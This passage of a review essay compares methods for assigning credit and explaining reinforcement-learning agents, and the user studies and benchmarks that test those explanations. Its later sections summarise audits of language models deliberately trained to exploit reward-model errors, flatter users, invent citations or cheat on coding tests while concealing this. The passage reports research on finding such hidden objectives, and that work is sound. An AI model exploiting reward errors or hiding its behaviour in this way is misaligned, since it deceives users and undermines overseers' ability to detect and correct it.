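The training experiments compared φ-PPO with ten other methods, including RUDDER, Synthetic Returns and COCOA, using 50 seeds per condition and up to 3,000 episodes per run. A run succeeded if, for 200 episodes in a row, the agent chose the best action more than 90% of the time in every state where the choice mattered.

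Without noise, several other methods matched or beat φ-PPO. This weakens the case that correct credit is what makes learning work, since Li and colleagues had judged those methods' credits wrong. They attribute φ-PPO's slight shortfall to estimating the credits from only one simulated alternative per episode.

They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward. Over 100 steps, this gives the return a standard deviation of about 29, while the best policies on the two branches differ by 0.45. With this noise, φ-PPO succeeded more often than every other method and was the fastest among successful runs. PPO and REINFORCE, two standard algorithms, failed. The paper's text mentions only noise levels of 0 and 3, so its written conclusions don't cover the levels of 10, 30 and 100 that also appear in the caption of the results figure.

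φ-PPO also had an advantage that the other methods lacked. To simulate an alternative, it has to restart the environment from a chosen state. Li and colleagues write that no method received extra access to the simulator, but their section on limitations says that their approach requires one. They did count the simulated steps, which double the cost of each episode here, and report that φ-PPO needed at most a quarter as many episodes. Counting steps makes the cost comparable, but doesn't give the other methods the same information.

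Two further tasks separate the effects of noise and delay. In the Fork task, only the first of 100 actions affects the final reward, and every reward has noise with a standard deviation of 10. φ-PPO succeeded in all of its 1,000 runs, REINFORCE in about 58% and PPO in about 5%. In the Combinatorial Lock, the agent must choose correctly up to 25 times in a row for a reward of 1, and at every step it can take a shortcut worth half as much. All the other methods had collapsed by the time the lock reached 15 steps, even though every run started with one perfect episode in memory. φ-PPO kept working on longer locks, but only with a replay system that favoured episodes with large credits. It used 16 simulated alternatives per episode and needed more simulation in total than the other methods.

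### DoorKey and the comparison policy

DoorKey is a small grid in which the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. Li and colleagues took one optimal path of 13 steps through a 5 × 5 version and computed its credits twice, each time with a different comparison policy.

| Part of the path | Compared with random actions | Compared with a navigator |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up the key (step 3) | about the same as other steps | a full share |
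| Unlocking the door (step 8) | about the same as other steps | a full share |
| Walking in the first room | about the same as other steps | a full share where the navigator would go wrong |
| Walking after the door | gradually less | about zero |

A random agent almost never completes the sequence, so every step is about equally necessary. Steps after the door get less credit because a random agent close to the goal sometimes reaches it by chance. The navigator always follows the shortest path to the goal but ignores walls, keys and doors. Once the door is open, it would make the same moves as the agent, so these moves get no credit. The steps it couldn't have made share the total equally. If there were eight such steps and the total were 1, each would get 1/8, compared with about 1/13 for each step in the random comparison.

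Both sets of credits are correct. The first compares the agent with random movement, and the second compares it with an agent that can already find its way. The credit for moving from S to A in the two-route task also depends on the comparison. It is 2.7 compared with the short route, 1.35 compared with tossing a coin between the routes, and 0 compared with a trained agent's own policy if that agent always takes the long route. Someone who asks how much the move was worth has to specify the comparison before anyone can score an answer.

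The credit measured by replacing an action also depends on the policy that acts afterward. Suppose the agent fails to pick up the key on step 3. A competent agent continuing from there can pick it up one step later and lose only about 1% of the reward, at DoorKey's discount factor of 0.99. If the remaining recorded moves are replayed unchanged, the door stays locked and the whole reward is lost. Methods that replace one turn of a language-model agent's conversation with a default have the same problem. *From Reasoning to Agentic* points out that changing either the default or the model that continues the conversation changes the quantity being estimated.

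### Whether the credits match the true causes

Li and colleagues claim that their credits align precisely with the true causes of reward. They judge this by four criteria: actions that don't affect the outcome get no credit, actions that do affect it get some, larger effects get more, and an action gets more credit when the comparison policy makes the relevant alternatives more likely. The criteria come from a framework that two of the three researchers helped develop. The first and third follow almost directly from the properties that define the Shapley value, so meeting them is about as informative as passing a sum check that the method satisfies by construction.

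The proof of the second criterion has a gap. It relies on the claim that if an action matters in at least one combination, its credit must differ from zero, but positive and negative effects can cancel. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 when two switches match. It leaves both off, while the comparison policy turns both on. Turning on the first switch alone loses the reward, and turning it on after the second restores it, so its credit is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. The second switch also gets zero credit, although the agent would have lost the reward by changing either switch alone.

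The environment's probabilities also don't determine what would have happened in a particular episode. Li and colleagues give an example in which a coin flip adds 0 or 100 to the return and the agent's action adds 0 or 1. Suppose the agent gets 101. If the coin would have landed the same way after the other action, the agent would have got 100, so its action's credit is 1. If the coin would have been flipped again, the agent would have got 50 on average, so the credit is 51. Both assumptions fit everything anyone could observe about the environment.

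Li and colleagues use the first assumption when they say that the effect in this example is exactly 1. But their simulation procedure redraws chance events on any step where the action changes, which gives an effect of 51 after a lucky flip and −49 after an unlucky one. On the luck branch, the same rule gives the irrelevant second action a credit of about 0.19 after a win, because changing it triggers a new coin flip. These errors cancel over many episodes, so they do little harm in training. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Look Back* about their own method, which predicts how an observed episode would have changed under different actions. They note that several causal models can fit the same environment, and that any of them gives an unbiased policy gradient. To explain a single episode, however, the designer has to state which random events stay fixed.

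The evidence for exact agreement is therefore strongest for average credits in small tasks that Li and colleagues designed. DoorKey came from elsewhere, but they interpreted its credits without an independent answer key. One would be fairly easy to make, because a 13-step path has 2¹³ = 8,192 possible sets of replaced actions, only twice the 4,096 samples they used. With about 400 states, a tester could calculate the exact expected return for every set and measure the error in each step's credit.

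## Tests in which a person or language model uses the explanation

A reader can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct attribution. If people are told that 3.6 of the long route's value of 11.7 comes from the coin and 8.1 from the gem, many would wrongly guess that the agent would still take this route without the coin. To avoid this mistake, they would need to see and compare the amounts for both routes. Scores that compare an attribution with a reference can't detect this problem, because they don't involve a reader.

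Designers who plant the rewards can measure such mistakes because they know which rewards shaped the agent. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) describes a test called goal prediction. Researchers write several reward functions for one environment and train an agent on each. They then show people an explanation of one agent's decisions and ask them to pick its goal from a list. Asking people to predict the agent's next action is more common and easier to set up, but they can often guess the answer, and a single action reveals little about an agent that takes hundreds to reach its goal.

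The explanation must not name the goal, but a value attribution can do so. If one agent gets reward only from dots, for example, an attribution of 100% to dots reveals the answer. The designer can avoid this by giving every agent the same reward sources but varying the size of each reward between agents. Gyevnar and Towers also recommend including a group that gets no explanation, since people may do better than chance without one.

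### Identifying a planted goal

*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) ran this test with four agents trained to play the video game Ms. Pacman.

| Goal | Reward |
|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 per dot |
| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 per energy pill, +1 per ghost eaten while it is blue |
| Survive | +0.5 per time step without losing a life |
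| Lose a life | −0.5 per time step alive |

The 100 participants, recruited online, each answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation. Guessing would have given an accuracy of 25%.

| Explanation | What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset similarity | a video of the agent acting from a similar position during training | 53.0% |
| Reward summary | text and a chart of the rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
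| Next action | a description of the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| SARFA | a saliency map of what most influenced the next action | 22.5% |

The most successful explanation, videos of the agent's behaviour, showed nothing about its critic's estimates. Even with the videos, participants identified the dot-eating agent only about 40% of the time, and slightly more of them thought it was pursuing energy pills and ghosts.

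The reward summary is the closest of the four explanations to a value attribution, since it comes from the method that splits a critic's value by time step. It beat chance by 9.9 percentage points, but 6.4 of those came from one goal, that of the agent trying to lose a life. Accuracy was 50.5% for that goal and averaged about 30% for the other three. Towers and colleagues note that only that goal had negative rewards, so participants could recognize it from the sign alone. A reader who looked only at the sign would get that goal right every time and have a one-in-three chance on each of the others, for an overall accuracy of 50%. Participants did considerably worse than that, so many of them apparently didn't use the sign.

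A preference for certain answers can also be mistaken for understanding. When participants were given the description of the next action, they identified the surviving agent's goal correctly 46.5% of the time. But they chose "survive" in 144 of their 400 answers (36%), so they would have been right about that goal 36% of the time even if their answers had been unrelated to the agent.

With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Participants most often mistook the dot-eater and the survivor for agents hunting energy pills and ghosts, the pill-and-ghost hunter for a survivor, and the agent trying to lose a life for a dot-eater. Towers and colleagues suggest that people and networks disagree about which features matter for a goal, so people consistently infer the wrong goal from the maps. This is plausible, but if everyone had guessed at random, the most common answer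 would still have been wrong for all four goals about 30% of the time. The best evidence for systematic confusion is that 37 of 100 answers identified the agent trying to lose a life as a dot-eater.

Participants' confidence poorly predicted whether they were right. With the videos, accuracy rose with confidence, from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 60% for "very confident" ones. But with saliency maps, participants were confident or very confident in 188 of 400 answers, and only 24% of these were correct. Their ratings of the explanations predicted accuracy no better. On a five-point scale for how well an explanation helped them understand the goal, the videos scored 3.56 and the next action 3.50, although accuracy with the two differed by 24 percentage points. The reward summary had the second-highest accuracy and the lowest ratings. Gyevnar and Towers had warned about this kind of mismatch,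 because a person with a strong but incorrect belief about an agent may be worse off than someone who saw no explanation.

The low accuracies may partly reflect problems with the survey. Some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, the survey had no attention checks after the opening questions, and the agents sometimes played badly for their own goals. No group went without an explanation. The closest substitute is the description of the next action, and accuracy was only about 6 points higher with the reward summary.

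### Earlier studies of reward decomposition

Reward decomposition, which shows people one bar per type of reward, had produced better results in earlier studies. For *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson and colleagues divided 124 people with no background in AI into four groups. All watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it repeatedly chose one of four objects to attack. One group saw only the game, while the others also saw saliency maps, reward bars, or both. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice before seeing it and any explanation their group received. At the end, they described in their own words how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions.

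People who saw reward bars gave better descriptions than those who didn't (p = 0.012). Saliency maps had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). The group that saw both explanations did better than the group that saw only the game (p = 0.005).

Participants' predictions of the agent's choices didn't improve in the same way. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with none was the most accurate. At one of these, the simple rule of attacking the weakest enemy gave the right answer, but people with both explanations tried to use everything they had seen. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

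In the same study, the reward bars showed amounts that are easy to misread. They predicted large losses from damaging friendly forts, even when the agent was about to attack an enemy. The agent had learned from a rule like drSARSA, so these losses made sense for the exploring policy. They didn't make sense for the trained agent that participants were watching, which almost never attacked its own side. Only eight people noticed that the agent's predictions included penalties they shouldn't have, and all eight had seen the bars.

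Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, planted priorities instead of separate goals. In a driving simulation, for example, one agent got a reward of 8 for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right-hand lane. For each pair of rewards, participants said which one the agent prioritized, or that it was indifferent between them. The results included 127 participants for the driving agents and 159 for agents playing Pacman. Half of the conditions included reward bars. The conditions also differed in whether participants saw randomly sampled moments or decisive ones chosen by an algorithm called HIGHLIGHTS.

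Reward bars significantly improved accuracy in both environments (p < 0.02 for driving and p < 0.001 for Pacman). For the driving agent described above, they raised the success rate from 18% to 44% with random moments and from 26% to 55% with decisive ones. The bars did not increase confidence or satisfaction in the driving study.

This is encouraging, but it isn't evidence that the amounts in the bars were correct. Septon and colleagues trained their agents with HRA, the rule whose components had large errors in the CliffWorld test, so participants may have identified the agents' priorities correctly from incorrect amounts. The answer key for Pacman is also less independent than the one for driving. The researchers couldn't determine each agent's preferences from the reward weights, partly because the maze contains far more ordinary dots than ghosts, so they observed the agents' actions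 and Q-values instead. The bars displayed those same Q-values, which gave them an advantage over the videos.

### Repairing a broken agent

An engineer usually wants to fix an agent, not pick its goal from a list. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs in Agents*, propose a benchmark called EvalXRL that tests this directly. They plant a fault in an agent's training code or environment and give the broken agent to a language model that can write and run code. The language model also gets the source code and one explanation method, which it can use repeatedly to test its ideas about the fault. It can then change the code, retrain the agent and submit the result. A separate program that it can't modify measures the repaired agent's performance and calculates a repair score:

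$$\text{score} = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{P_{\text{post}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}\right)$$

The three P terms are the performance of the repaired agent, the broken agent and an agent that never had the fault. The clip sets negative scores to 0 and scores above 1 to 1. Suppose the broken agent earns 4 points per episode and the fault-free one earns 12. A repaired agent that earns 10 gets a score of (10 − 4)/(12 − 4) = 0.75.

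One of the proposed environments, Treasure Grid, is close to the planted environments discussed so far. It is a 6 × 6 grid with large treasures worth 10, small ones worth 1 and pits worth −5. The faults include:

- clipping the rewards, so that large and small treasures look equally valuable in training
- adding a penalty for each step that makes the agent hover near small treasures
- lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.3
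- cutting the reward for a large treasure from 10 to 1.5

All four faults can make an agent settle for small treasures, but a correct value attribution could distinguish some of them. With a discount factor of 0.3, a large treasure contributes 10 on the move that reaches it, 3 one move earlier and 0.9 two moves earlier, which is less than a small treasure next to the agent contributes. If the reward for large treasures is reduced instead, the contribution is only 1.5 on the final move and barely changes with distance.

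The test has two controls. In one, the language model gets no explanation method and has only the code and the agent to work from. In the other, called the cheat oracle, it gets a plain description of the fault. A method's main result is its improvement over the control with no method. If the repaired agent earned 9 points without an explanation, its score would be 0.625, so the method that led to 0.75 would have improved the score by 0.125. The oracle's score shows how much of the difficulty remains once the model has been told the fault. Rachum and colleagues don't expect this score always to reach 1, since implementing a fix can be harder than finding the fault.

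They also predict that at least one method will make repairs significantly worse for at least one fault. This could happen if an explanation accurately describes a symptom rather than the cause. For instance, an attribution might correctly show that the agent expects most of its reward from small treasures, and the language model might then raise the reward for large ones when the fault is the discount factor. To measure harm, the benchmark also uses the score without clipping, so an agent that earns only 2 points after the repair gets −0.25 instead of 0.

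The language model can read the code, which may weaken the test. A discount factor of 0.3 is easy to spot, and Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that a model may have seen similar bugs during its own training. If the model repairs an agent to a score of 0.95 without any explanation, no method can improve the clipped score by more than 0.05.

Rachum and colleagues published EvalXRL in August 2026 as a design with no results. They called a pilot their immediate next step, but none seems to have appeared as of October 2026. The earlier evidence they review is mixed. When Olson and colleagues hid the player's ship from a Space Invaders agent, explanations based on altered game states raised the share of non-experts who identified the flaw from 57% to 90%. But in ALMANACS, which used a language model as the reader, no explanation method did better than giving no explanation.

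### Language models with a hidden objective

Researchers have run comparable tests on language models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit errors in the reward models that score its responses. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 such errors, including scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of these errors and for hiding that it did so.

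Before anyone investigated the model, the researchers checked that it had the objective. The model also exploited the five errors they had left out of the second stage and new ones described in its prompt, which suggests that it had learned a general objective rather than 47 separate habits. This check serves the same purpose as testing a critic before scoring an attribution of its value.

Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. Three had access to its training data and discovered the invented documents after a total of 1.5, 10 and 31 hours. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed after more than 70 hours. The fastest team used a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a network's activations into features that people can often interpret. But Marks and colleagues later found that a simpler method, searching the training data by meaning, could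 have led to the same solution. Teams could discover the objective with the right access, but four teams with different sizes and backgrounds are too few to rank the tools.

A language model can repeat an audit many times, whereas people can't repeat one once they know the answer. Bricken and colleagues gave the same challenge to an automated investigator in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), and it also found the hidden goal. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues extended this approach to 56 models in *AuditBench* (2026). They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user or inventing citations. For each behaviour they trained four models, one for each combination of two ways to plant the behaviour and two ways to teach the model to conceal it.

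The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model under test, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with another model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
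| Text completion, with the investigator writing its own prompts | about 35% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

Sheshadri and colleagues call this problem the *tool-to-agent gap*, meaning that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the investigator. They give three reasons for it. First, investigators sometimes ignored a useful tool. Two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion never used it. Second, some tools distracted investigators. Steering, for example, made models report faults they didn't have, which led investigators to follow false leads. Third, investigators sometimes couldn't turn relevant evidence into the right hypothesis. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the format of programming problems, but investigators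 kept asking general questions about coding.

A correct value attribution could fail for the same reasons. In the two-route task, an investigator might look only at the long route's amounts, or see the amounts for both routes but not subtract one from the other.

The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Tools that examine a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training in concealing it. On models with stronger concealment training, the tools lowered the success rate by about 4 percentage points. Rachum and colleagues say that Zhong and colleagues reached a similar result in Pando (2026), where most methods that examine internals did not outperform ordinary prompting with the same budget.

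### Whether planted faults stand for real ones

A planted fault has a known cause, and researchers can test every method on the same one. Real bugs often involve project-specific details that make them hard to isolate. Rachum and colleagues based their faults partly on published lists of real ones, but acknowledge that their selection leaves out common problems such as errors in data processing and mismatches between the software used in training and in deployment. A good score on EvalXRL would therefore be evidence about how a method performs on the planted bugs rather than on those found in practice.

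A fault planted in a language model can be too easy to find. Marks and colleagues note that their model's behaviour relied on information stated outright in a small part of its training data. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into a model separately, and cite evidence that such narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of the network. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) uses this by keeping only the main direction in which training changed the weights, which isolates the planted behaviour. A problem that emerged gradually from a lot of ordinary training might be spread too widely for this method to isolate.

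A tool that fails on planted faults will probably also fail on real ones if the planted faults are easier in every respect. But both studies also trained their models to conceal the behaviour, which many real faults don't involve, so a failure might be due to the concealment. The best protection against this is to plant the same behaviour in several ways and check whether the ranking of the methods stays the same. AuditBench did this, and the ranking often changed.

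### Usefulness or correctness

Measuring usefulness makes sense because people want explanations in order to do something with them. It also lets researchers compare very different methods. A video, a saliency map and a list of amounts have no common measure of error, but researchers can count how many faults each one helps someone fix. Measuring usefulness would also reveal when a method is accurate but impossible to understand.

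The objection to these tests is that usefulness depends on the reader, the question and the presentation as well as the method. Rachum and colleagues accept that an EvalXRL score measures a method together with its documentation and examples, and that a method could help with repairs without improving understanding. They also warn that language models read text differently from how people read pictures, so they treat their benchmark as a filter and not as a substitute for testing on people.

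An incorrect explanation can also lead to the right answer. Suppose readers of three attributions know that the short route is worth 9.0 and must predict which route a retrained agent would take after a change to the coin. They subtract the lost part of the coin's amount from 11.7 and compare the result with 9.0.

| Amounts shown for the long route | If the coin disappears | If the coin's reward is halved |
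|---|---|---|
| Coin 3.6, gem 8.1 (correct) | 8.1: short route, right | 9.9: long route, right |
| Coin 5.85, gem 5.85 | 5.85: short route, right | 8.8: short route, wrong |
| Coin 1.2, gem 10.5 | 10.5: long route, wrong | 11.1: long route, right |

If every question were about removing the coin, the equal split would score as high as the correct attribution. If every question were about halving the reward, the attribution with the largest total error would get a perfect score. Usefulness can serve as a measure of correctness only if the questions are varied enough to reveal each kind of error, and a designer can't be sure they are without knowing the correct amounts.

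Correctness alone isn't enough either, as the misreading of the 3.6 and 8.1 showed. In a planted environment, the designer can measure both by asking four groups of readers the same questions. The first group gets the reference decomposition, the second gets the method's attribution, the third gets the reference with the coin's and gem's amounts swapped, and the fourth gets no explanation. If the first group does no better than the fourth, the problem is in the presentation or the questions, and a more accurate method wouldn't help. If the first group does well and the second does badly, the problem is in the attribution. If the third group does as well as the first, readers aren't getting their answers from the explanation.
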